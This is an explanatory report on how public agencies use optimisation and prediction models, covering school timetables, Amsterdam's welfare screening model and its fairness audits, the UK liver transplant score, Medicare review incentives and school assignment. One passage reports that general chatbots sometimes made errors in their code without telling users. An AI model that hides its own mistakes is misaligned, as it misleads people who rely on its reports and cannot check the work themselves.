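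According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, he and his colleagues learned from Boston that a timetable had to keep bus costs under control, but that it was more important to let people who knew the district explore the options. The researchers therefore looked for good enough timetables rather than the single best one. They used a much simpler estimate of transport costs, which let the computer produce a timetable in tens of seconds instead of Boston's 30 minutes. They then put a few thousand reasonable options in a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes to add conditions and see which timetables remained.

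This approach is called *interactive optimisation*. The user sees a solution, notices something wrong with it, adds or removes a condition, and gets another. This can reveal a missing goal early. For example, an official who sees an elementary school's start time moving by two hours can rule that out before any parent hears of it.

*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* includes a simple mathematical model of how researchers and policymakers work together. Its main conclusion is that reducing how often each team has to wait for the other matters more than making either team faster. Suppose officials need 20 rounds of changes, and each round takes a week to arrange a meeting and 30 minutes of computing. Cutting the computing time to 30 seconds saves less than ten hours in total, while giving officials a tool they can use themselves saves most of the 20 weeks. Speed is still necessary,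 because few people would use a tool that took half an hour to respond.

By April 2021 the district had a timetable in which every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many nearby elementary schools would also finish at the same time, so that their teachers could train together. Officials know about this sort of goal, but outside researchers may not.

The researchers say the project updated the schedules of all 133 schools, but many start times stayed the same. In its May announcement, SFUSD (2021) gave this breakdown for 127 schools.

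| Change in start time | Schools |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| Less than 10 minutes | 9 |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 18 |
| 40 to 50 minutes | 37 |
| An hour or more | 15 |

The savings are also less certain than the usual figure suggests. The district expected to save about $3 million a year, and the researchers later estimated nearly $5.5 million. The two estimates may count different things or use different baselines, but neither account explains the difference.

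### Who answered the San Francisco survey

The researchers' evidence that families liked the result comes from a survey in spring 2022, almost a year after the change. SFUSD (2022) emailed a personal link to all families and staff at elementary and K–8 schools, partly to help plan new enrolment zones. It did not survey high schools, although the purpose of the state law was to make high schools start later.

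A survey of parents and staff drew only 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank, according to *Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student poster that analyses the survey. A reader could easily mistake the larger figures in two other sources for the number of replies. The abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* refers to a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff. INFORMS's press release *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) puts the number at nearly 28,000 and says that a majority approved of the changes.

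The larger number, 27,000, is almost certainly the number of people invited. That would make 6,304 replies a response rate of about 23%, which is within the range Patel gives for individual schools (under 10% to almost 50%). If 27,000 people had replied at those rates, the district would have had to invite well over 54,000 parents and staff at elementary and K–8 schools alone, but it had only a little over 50,000 pupils of all ages. None of the sources states the number of invitations outright. Patel might instead have had only part of the data, but that is much less likely.

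The average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

| Group | Mean score | Compared with the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 | +0.42 |
| Asian | 3.41 | +0.15 |
| Two or more races | 3.25 | −0.01 |
| White | 3.24 | −0.02 |
| Filipino | 3.14 | −0.12 |
| Declined to state | 3.11 | −0.15 |
| African American | 2.98 | −0.28 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 | −0.36 |

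The overall result was mildly positive, but two groups averaged slightly below neutral. Patel does not give the number of people in each group, so some of these averages may be based on few replies.

Patel concluded that the sample was representative, because adjusting it to match the district's pupils by race, language or school changed the average by no more than 0.04. This shows that the mix of groups hardly affected the result, but it can't show whether respondents felt the same as non-respondents in the same group. None of the adjustments on the poster was for income or working hours.

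Satisfaction depended much more on whether parents got the time they wanted. Parents whose school had their first choice of the three start times gave an average rating of 4.09, compared with 2.73 for a second choice and 1.84 for a third. If these three groups include all respondents, the overall average of 3.26 implies that between 39% and 63% had their first choice. The share would be 39% if everyone else got their second choice, and 63% if everyone else got their third. A majority may well have approved, as the press release says, but the average alone is not enough to establish it.

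The survey's timing probably made the results more favourable. After almost a year, families had rearranged their work and childcare around the new times, and some may have come to prefer them for that reason. Boston's parents were reacting to a disruption they still faced. Surveys before the change and a year later would have shown how much people adapted.

### How far the comparison goes

San Francisco's success is encouraging for interactive optimisation, but the two cities differed in many other ways.

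| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the district keep its old times? | Yes | Not for high schools and middle schools that started too early |
| Were families using the old times? | Yes | Not for over a year, because of the pandemic |
| Schools with a new start time | 84% | About 62% |
| Largest changes | 17 elementary schools by two hours or more | 15 schools by an hour or more |
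| Notice given | About nine months | Under three months |
| Who explored the options | Researchers, on behalf of officials | Officials, with a spreadsheet |

The state law limited what protesters could achieve in San Francisco. Protesters in Boston could demand the old timetable and get it, but many San Francisco high schools would have had to change their start times within a year whatever parents said, and the bus schedule tied other schools' start times to theirs. Classroom closures also made the change easier, because families had to rebuild their routines in August 2021 anyway.

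San Francisco's plan was also less disruptive. The tool may be part of the reason, since INFORMS says it let officials see how much each option would disrupt existing routines. That would fit the explanation that Boston's formula didn't include limiting disruption as a goal. But San Francisco's schools already started at many times across the morning, so some were bound to be close to one of the three new slots. Nobody has compared the timetable with one the same officials would have chosen without the tool.

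Families in San Francisco had far less notice than those in Boston, so notice cannot explain San Francisco's success. It is also unclear whether they had much more influence. Drossman and colleagues include parents and principals among the people who used the interactive tools, but the accounts by UVA Darden and INFORMS describe policymakers and district leaders using them. If only officials used them, families had to rely on those officials to anticipate their needs. Officials can anticipate some of these needs, and in San Francisco they apparently did so well enough to avoid a revolt.

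Conversational AI could make such tools easier for parents to use. In simulations, Drossman and colleagues compared general chatbots with agents that had instructions and software designed for school timetables. The specialised agents found better timetables in fewer exchanges, although the gap narrowed with newer language models. General chatbots sometimes tried to list timetables instead of using an optimisation program, or made mistakes in their code without telling the user. An experienced transport official might notice that a timetable did not meet one of her conditions, but a parent might not.

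Even if a flawless agent helped each parent find the timetable that suited them best, the district would still have to choose one for everybody. A more useful tool for a public meeting might show how a proposed condition, such as Wu's one-hour limit, would affect the number of buses needed, teenagers' sleep and how late young children finish school. The *Boston Globe* published a similar simulation, which let readers vary cost, parents' preferences and pupils' health, but only after the superintendent had withdrawn the plan.

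## Audits of live systems: welfare screening, liver transplants and Medicare review

Boston's parents could see their own school's new start time, but people whose welfare applications go to an investigator, or who wait another year for a liver, cannot tell whether the formula behind the decision treats people like them worse than others. Finding out requires someone to collect the outcomes and compare them between groups. Journalists and city staff did this for a machine-learning model that screened welfare applications in Amsterdam, and researchers and health officials did it for the statistical score that ranks liver patients in the United Kingdom. Since January 2026, companies using AI have reviewed some treatment requests for Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and the government pays them a share of the spending they prevent.

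### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may request bank records or summon the applicant to city hall, and they sometimes visit the home unannounced. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) cites a city policy adviser as saying that more than half of these investigations end without evidence of wrongdoing.

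Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its own staff. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was to keep people from going into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

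Dutch officials had reason to be careful because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, with the help of an algorithm that built risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Under the procedure in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement employee then checked whether the case needed investigating, a second employee investigated it, and a third made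 the final decision.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a proxy for whether it contained a serious error. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists that audited the model, identified two weaknesses in the training data. City staff had applied the label subjectively, as the city admitted, so the model could learn any prejudice in their judgements. The data also covered only people already chosen for investigation. More than half of them had the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the population the model would screen. A model trained on such data will predict far too many problems among ordinary applicants unless its developers correct for the difference.

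### The advice to stop

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, did not approve. Its members were benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives of the people the system would screen. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, and two further meetings did not persuade it.

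In March 2022 the council advised the city to abandon the project. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's objections. Members thought it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk. They worried that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. They also considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.

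The developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate, took more care over personal data, and continued the project. The council therefore had more say over the model's inputs than participants had in most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, but it could not decide whether the city used a model at all. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the group was too emotional and doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He may be right that no redesign would have persuaded the whole council, since removing age would not satisfy a member who thought the city should not profile applicants.

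Elected politicians had even less influence at this stage. City council members learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it, when staff had already been working on the model for years.

### Four ways to count unfair errors

The city then had to decide what a fair model would be. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for Smart Check as it was before the city tried to correct it. "Blameless" here means the application did not warrant an investigation.

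| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse on the last, since flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. The figures imply that the city labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. If those labels were biased, so is every measure except the first.

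An invented example with lower error rates shows how the measures conflict. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and serious errors are twice as common in group B. The table compares two ways a system might treat group B.

| | Group A | Group B, if the system finds the same share of errors | Group B, if the system flags the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with serious errors | 100 | 200 | 200 |
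| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | **4%** | **4%** | **4%** |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 4.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Share of serious errors found | 60% | 60% | 30% |

In both cases the system wrongly flags 4% of each group. In the first, it flags group B more often, and a flag on someone in group A is more likely to be wrong. In the second, those two differences disappear, but the system misses 70% of the errors in group B. In both cases, blameless people in group B are slightly more likely to be flagged than those in group A, because each group has 40 wrongful flags and group B has fewer blameless people.

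Lighthouse Reports describes the conflict between fairness measures as mathematically guaranteed and compares it to a game of whack-a-mole. The conflict is guaranteed if the aim is to make every measure equal across groups. If applicants in one group make serious errors more often and the system wrongly flags anyone, the groups cannot match on both the share of all applicants wrongly flagged and the share of blameless applicants flagged. A more accurate model could still shrink several gaps together, so reducing one gap doesn't always widen another.

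Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation harms people and it wanted each group to bear the same amount of that harm. It decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong, which it thought measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible, but an applicant who has filled in the form correctly might prefer a standard based on her own chance of being investigated anyway. If the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the Dutch figure, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant.

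### Correcting the model

In May 2022 the city tested the first version on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

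Unusually, the city also measured its own caseworkers' errors. These ran in the opposite direction to the model's, with caseworkers more often wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, nobody could have known whether the model was increasing an existing bias or introducing a new one.

To correct the model, the developers *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy. The developers could count each Western case with the label as 1.25 cases and each non-Western case with the label as 0.83, and do the reverse for cases without the label. Half of each group in the weighted data would then be labelled investigation-worthy, so the model would be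 less likely to associate characteristics common among non-Western applicants with risk.

This worked on the test data. Applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities were now wrongly flagged at nearly the same rate, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The original figures show why. If the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged had fallen to 13.7% and the share correctly flagged had stayed the same, only 28% of flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants.

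Reweighting by nationality also increased the bias against parents, who were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city had not checked for this, a spokesperson later confirmed, so it came to light only when the journalists ran their own tests. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model can be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Auditors compare only the groups that someone thought to list, and bias against smaller groups is harder to detect because they contain fewer cases.

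### Two accounts of the 2023 pilot

In the pilot, flags had real consequences. The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says the live phase ran from June to August. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. The city and the journalists described the results very differently.

| | City's account | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding applications that needed investigating | Seemed better than the old method | Hardly better than the old method |
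| Burden on applicants | Fewer wrongful flags | More investigations |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women 22% more likely than men to get a wrongful flag, and Dutch nationals more likely than others |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. The two sides may have counted different things, since a flag led to a preliminary check before any full investigation. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. In the Pulitzer Center's version, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, which would have made that comparison possible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim about improvement relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. The city could have avoided this problem by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

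Cases worth investigating were so common in the training data that a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the excess of investigations. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

A higher threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody has established the cause. Chance may have played a part. If half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the rates were 24.4% and 20%, it would occur only about one time in 30. The same 22% gap could therefore fit either the city's "inconclusive" or the journalists' "biased", depending on how many applicants were wrongly flagged.

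The apparent bias may also have come from the city staff who decided, under both screening methods, whether a flag had been justified. The pilot's mistakes fell on women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly selected before. If staff cleared people in these groups more readily, both methods would appear biased against them, however the cases had been chosen. The audit could not test this because it had no measure of error independent of staff judgements.

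The journalists also depended on Amsterdam for their data. Privacy law prevented officials from sharing individual records, so the city ran the tests and returned totals. It could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall findings. Amsterdam was far more open than other governments the same journalists had investigated. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to test its model for disproportionate flagging, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias.

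### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot, as De Zwart had recommended earlier that month. The city could not be certain that the model avoided discrimination, and he later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing. The project's staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but the city council supported the alderman's decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

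openresearch.amsterdam presents this as a success for citizen participation, because the politicians' concerns matched those of the Participation Council. They did overlap on discrimination. But the council had also objected to screening everyone's data for the sake of a few irregular applications, and that objection would have applied equally to a perfectly unbiased model. Had the pilot's bias figures been clean, the city would probably have continued against the council's advice. The council itself no longer exists, as the city discontinued it in 2024.

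When the city stopped the pilot, screening went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, found this hard to accept. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has repeatedly postponed it. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, was unsurprised, since the council had always said that the existing system discriminated too. She and other advocates had wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the burden of documenting every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Comparing Smart Check's error rates could not have produced any of these proposals, because they concern what the city should have been doing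 instead.

### How the UK ranks liver patients

Smart Check's developers argued over how to distribute mistakes, whereas the dispute over liver transplants in Britain is about the objective itself, including its time limit.

In March 2018 the UK began using the National Liver Offering Scheme for livers from donors who have died of brain injury, which make up about half of all donated livers. For each liver, a computer calculates a *transplant benefit score* for the adults on the national waiting list who have chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The score combines 21 characteristics of the patient with 7 of the donor, according to BMJ Blogs. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

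The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the health service considered. Prioritising *need* would mean treating whoever would die soonest without a transplant, and prioritising *utility* would mean treating whoever would live longest with one. Prioritising *benefit* would mean treating whoever had the largest difference between expected survival with a transplant and without one. A working group set up in 2013 was instructed to seek the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. In November 2014 it recommended benefit, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The agency says it also discussed the principles with patient groups at annual meetings.

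The score measures the benefit of a transplant over five years, not a whole lifetime, by comparing predicted survival with and without it. Suppose Nina is 30, Oscar is 65, and doctors could predict their survival exactly.

| | Nina, 30 | Oscar, 65 | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years she or he would live without a transplant | 3 | 1 | Oscar, by need |
| Years with a transplant | 35 | 12 | Nina, by utility |
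| Lifetime gain | 32 | 11 | Nina, by lifetime benefit |
| Gain within five years | 2 | 4 | Oscar, by five-year benefit |

The score counts at most five years of survival after a transplant, so Nina's 35 years and Oscar's 12 both count as five. Once almost everyone can expect to survive five years with a new liver, patients' scores differ only by how soon they would die without one, and a score designed to balance need against utility measures only need.

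This is close to what happens in practice. Researchers modelled the score using the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. Median predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same for patients aged 60 or over (1,599 days) as for those aged 25 to 49 (1,573 days), and neither group could score much higher because five years is 1,826 days. Without a transplant, however, predicted survival was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. As a result, the median benefit score was 1,317 for older patients and 706 for younger ones, although the two groups were equally ill on the usual British scale of liver disease.

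On that scale, a patient normally needs at least 49 points to join the waiting list. The same modelling showed that some older patients with fewer than 49 points could reach a benefit score likely to bring an offer, while many younger patients would need more than 60.

### A limit on data or a judgement about age

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, attributes the health service's limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. The groups argue that more data now exist and that the score should put more emphasis on years gained after the fifth.

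If the limit were lengthened to ten years, Oscar would still come first, with a gain of 9 years to Nina's 7. Nina would overtake him only if the limit were longer than 14 years. Predictions that far ahead are much less certain. A lifetime measure would also push many older patients down the list, which they could fairly call another kind of age discrimination.

The limit may also matter less than the predictions of survival without a transplant. If people in their sixties do die much sooner than equally ill people in their thirties, the score works as its designers intended, and critics have to object to the goal itself. If the predictions are wrong, the score fails by its designers' own standard. The Edinburgh researchers suspected that biases in waiting-list data made the predictions less accurate. One difficulty is that once a patient gets a transplant, nobody can observe how long she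 would have lived without it, and the most urgent patients tend to be treated first.

An early argument for age-neutral scoring relied on practice abroad. In the same comparison, neither the American system nor Eurotransplant, which serves several European countries, gave priority by age. But a score that ignores age also ignores any real difference between age groups in how soon people die.

According to TechInformed, public criticism grew when figures reported by the BBC showed that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. In a reply quoted by agediscrimination.info, the health service said that it made tough choices to save as many lives as possible. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argued in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however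 ill they became. The Edinburgh results support the milder claim that many younger patients faced a much higher bar, but not an impossible one.

Younger patients can also receive livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which doctors at each transplant centre allocate without using the national score. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to an official review, calls this route a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that often begins in a person's twenties or thirties. Clinicians have used the route to compensate for the score, but these livers carry about twice the risk of failure. An audit of the formula alone would miss both the extra transplants and the extra risk.

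### Deaths on the waiting list

The best defence of the score is that it reduced deaths, at least at first. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, an evaluation of its first two years, reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and that survival after transplantation did not worsen. Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups. This suggests that older patients had been dying at higher rates under the earlier rules, and that part of the longer wait for younger patients came from correcting this.

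Later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* follows patients until September 2025.

| Patients who died waiting or became too ill to stay on the list | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining | 10–11% | 6–12%, depending on the year |
| Within two years of joining | 12–14% | 9–14%, depending on the year |

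The scheme did much better than the old rules in its best years but no better in its worst. The pandemic disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021, and the mix of patients and donors changes over time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of either result is due to the score. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

Monitoring has also found mistakes in how the scheme runs, which a debate about whether benefit is the right goal could not have revealed. When the agency updated its kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019, it accidentally made an untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared as candidates for a liver and took eight days to remove. In October 2022 the agency re-estimated the formula, and seven months later it set one factor, whether the patient was already in hospital, to zero. The patient groups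 add that the agency had to adjust the score after the score unintentionally affected people with liver cancer.

### The suffering that survival leaves out

The patient groups' other main complaint is that the score takes no account of how people live while they wait, which data on deaths and waiting times would not reveal. One patient in the joint statement waited more than three years and spent much of that time asleep on a sofa, too ill to work. Another had such severe itching that she hardly slept for two years. Some reported suicidal thoughts. A formula based on survival will give a low rank to someone whose illness ruins her life but is unlikely to kill her soon.

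The scheme only partly makes up for this missing goal. Some patients with unusual conditions, including severe itching, are on a separate list, which ranks them by waiting time. The computer randomly assigns this list about one in ten of the livers that reach the ordinary stage of the scheme. That share protects the group as a whole but does not reflect how badly each patient is suffering.

The health service reviewed the scheme in 2025 and asked patients and families for their views on its goals. By September, a draft report had recommended that the score stop using age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a way for patients to appeal and a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life and further clinical factors. The charity PSC Support welcomed these proposals but agreed with the reviewers that doctors do not yet have a well-tested way to measure quality of life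 for this purpose. It was also concerned that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director announced in his December 2025 message that the review was complete and that implementation would follow (Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*). The allocation policy in force from October 2025 still defined benefit in the old way, and the agency's web page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still presents the benefit score as the current method. The formula's critics have prevailed in the review, but patients like Nina may not yet have seen any difference.

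The agency can act faster when the change is simple. On December 2, 2026, it announced that children would have much higher priority for hearts from donors aged 16 or over from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Doctors and families had protested that children were waiting five times longer than adults. Giving one group higher priority takes a single rule, whereas a new liver score needs new predictions, measures and software.

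### Paying Medicare's reviewers from the savings

The official body that calculates the score in the liver scheme has no financial interest in who comes first, but reviewers in the American WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) trial do have a financial interest in the outcome. The six-year trial covers New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired technology companies to check whether certain treatments meet its coverage rules. These include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor can request approval beforehand, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

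Under the terms CMS published in 2025, the companies earn a share of the spending their reviews avert, adjusted for the quality of their work. Averted spending is a flawed proxy for averted waste, because refusing a $20,000 implant saves the same amount whether or not the patient needs it. If a company's share were 10%, it would earn $2,000 either way, provided the refusal stood. Hospital groups and members of Congress have objected that this rewards companies for denying care.

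CMS requires a licensed clinician, not an algorithm, to make any decision that a request fails the coverage rules. Emergency care is exempt, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. These safeguards should catch some mistakes, but the clinician works for a company that gains from refusals, and resubmission helps only patients whose doctors have time to persist.

Appeal figures would be a poor test of whether the incentive distorts decisions. Suppose the companies refuse 1,000 requests, doctors challenge 100 of the refusals, and 60 of the challenges succeed. The companies could say that only 6% of their refusals were wrong, but if the 900 unchallenged refusals were just as weak, the true figure would be 60%. To estimate the true figure, CMS could have independent clinicians, whose pay did not depend on their findings, review a random sample of refusals and approvals.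 Because the accounts would record only a saving when a patient gave up on a treatment she needed, CMS could also follow the patients and compare them with similar patients in states outside the trial.

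## Interviews and workshops with affected people

Interviews and workshops let affected people explain their answers and raise matters that nobody asked about. Audits and surveys are limited to measures and questions chosen in advance. San Francisco's school district had thousands of ranked lists from families, but the lists alone could not show why its assignment system was failing.

### What the ranked lists left out

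The district wanted the system to reduce racial isolation, give families fair access to good programmes and make the process transparent. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) studied why it fell short. They interviewed 13 parents by phone for 45 minutes each, analysed 128 Reddit posts by 83 people, and examined 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. The interviews began more than a year after the school board voted in 2018 to replace the system, so the study could not have prompted that decision.

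The algorithm's designers assumed that families would know which schools they preferred and report this honestly. In theory, families have no reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose a family likes school A best, then B, then C. Leaving B and C off the list does not improve its chance of getting A, and if A is full, the family may end up at a school it never listed.

None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood how the algorithm worked. Other parents had advised one of them to list as many schools as possible, or to list only two for a better chance of getting them. Listing only two does not improve the chance of getting them, and the district would misread such a list as a lack of interest in every other school. Parents call the system "the lottery", although chance only breaks ties between applicants with the same priority.

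Robertson and colleagues suspect that better-off families try harder to game the school assignment system. Families who had priority because they lived in areas with the lowest-scoring schools listed 5.5 schools on average, while other families listed 11.6. White families listed 16.5. This is weak evidence of gaming, because a long list is sensible for any family that cannot count on its first choice. Among families with priority, 96% got their first choice, compared with 58% of other families.

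The designers also assumed that every family could use every school. One parent without a car, whose kindergartner had special needs, objected when a district counsellor suggested a school three blocks uphill. The parent would leave that school off an application form, which would look as if they thought it was a bad school.

Getting their first choice did not put children with priority on equal terms with other children. On average, they enrolled in schools where 45% of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 32% at schools in their own neighbourhoods and 57% at the schools where other children enrolled. By this rough measure, the system closed about half of the gap. The interviews cannot explain the remaining half because they included few such families. Of the 12 parents who described themselves, one had a low income, none was Black, and all lived in households where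 a parent had a degree.

Two further assumptions failed. Designers expected competition to push unpopular schools to improve, but parents relied on reputation and test scores, and unpopular schools lacked the resources to attract them. Designers also expected neighbourhood schools to have room for local children, but some did not.

Diversity was an official aim of the policy, but apart from the priority rule it had no part in what the algorithm optimised.

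### Drawing school zones

In December 2020 the board approved a plan to divide the city into zones. Families would rank only the schools in their own zone, which would shorten journeys. If each zone combined richer and poorer neighbourhoods, schools might also become more diverse.

In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo drew possible maps with integer programs and related search methods. A program assigns each of the city's roughly 6,000 census blocks to a zone. Each zone must be in one piece, and the zones should be similar in their balance of seats and pupils and in their racial and economic mix. The researchers found that no map could satisfy all of the district's ideal constraints, which included exact racial balance.

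For example, four neighbourhoods might lie in a row, each with 100 children, of whom 80%, 60%, 20% and 20% come from poor families. Two connected zones of equal size would have 70% and 20% poor children, a gap of 50 points. If the zones can differ in size, the first three neighbourhoods can form one zone with 53% poor children, and the fourth can form another with 20%. The gap falls to 33 points, but one zone is now three times as big as the other. Somebody has to decide whether the better balance is worth the difference in size.

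The researchers explored such trade-offs with district staff in rounds, much like the work on the city's start times. They changed the measures, added constraints or loosened limits in response to staff feedback on each set of maps. Because the ideal zones did not exist, a questionnaire about them would not have been enough.

Families had a more indirect role. The researchers used past applications to estimate how families would choose schools, so anything missing from those applications is also missing from the estimates. If a parent left out a school because she had no way to get there, the model treats the omission as a preference against the school.

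In the simulations, only the maps with six or seven large zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the percentage of historically underserved pupils in them. A map with 18 small zones placed many more children within half a mile of their school. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) reprints the abstract of a later paper from the same collaboration, which also tested citywide choice with some reserved places and priority by distance. That policy could reduce segregation further than zones but made families' assignments less predictable, so no policy was best on every goal.

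The district never put the zones into effect. They were originally due to start in 2023–24 (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*, 2021). The date had slipped by October 2022, and SFUSD's *Extending Student Assignment Policy Timeline by One Year to 2026-27* (2022) announced another delay so that the maps could reflect the district's priorities. SFUSD then abandoned the 2026–27 start in its *April 2025 Update* (2025), citing only "district circumstances".

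Staff gave the board a fuller explanation in August 2026. According to SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026), they had found that assignment rules alone could do little for diversity. Even large zones could not guarantee every child a place near home unless the district also moved some programmes, because about 40% of elementary places are in citywide or language programmes that are not tied to a neighbourhood.

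The board set the zones aside in October 2026 when it voted for neighbourhood schools, though SFUSD (2026) describes that vote as setting a direction. The final vote is due on April 13, 2027.

### Families who object to prediction itself

Parents in San Francisco mostly wanted a better way to assign school places. In child welfare, some affected people question whether agencies should use prediction at all.

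In August 2016, Allegheny County began giving its child abuse hotline staff scores from 1 to 20 for reported families. The model behind the scores predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Because the authorities decide on removals, the model partly predicts how officials will behave.

In 2023 Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, published an audit of the tool's design. They argued that design choices that looked technical were policy choices. For example, a parent's past contact with public services or the justice system, which the family cannot change, can raise the family's score. The tool also gives a household the highest score of any child in it. If each child had an independent 10% chance of a high score, a household with four children would have a 34% chance of getting one, compared with 10% for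 a household with one child. Siblings' scores are not independent, so the real difference is smaller, but the rule still disadvantages large families.

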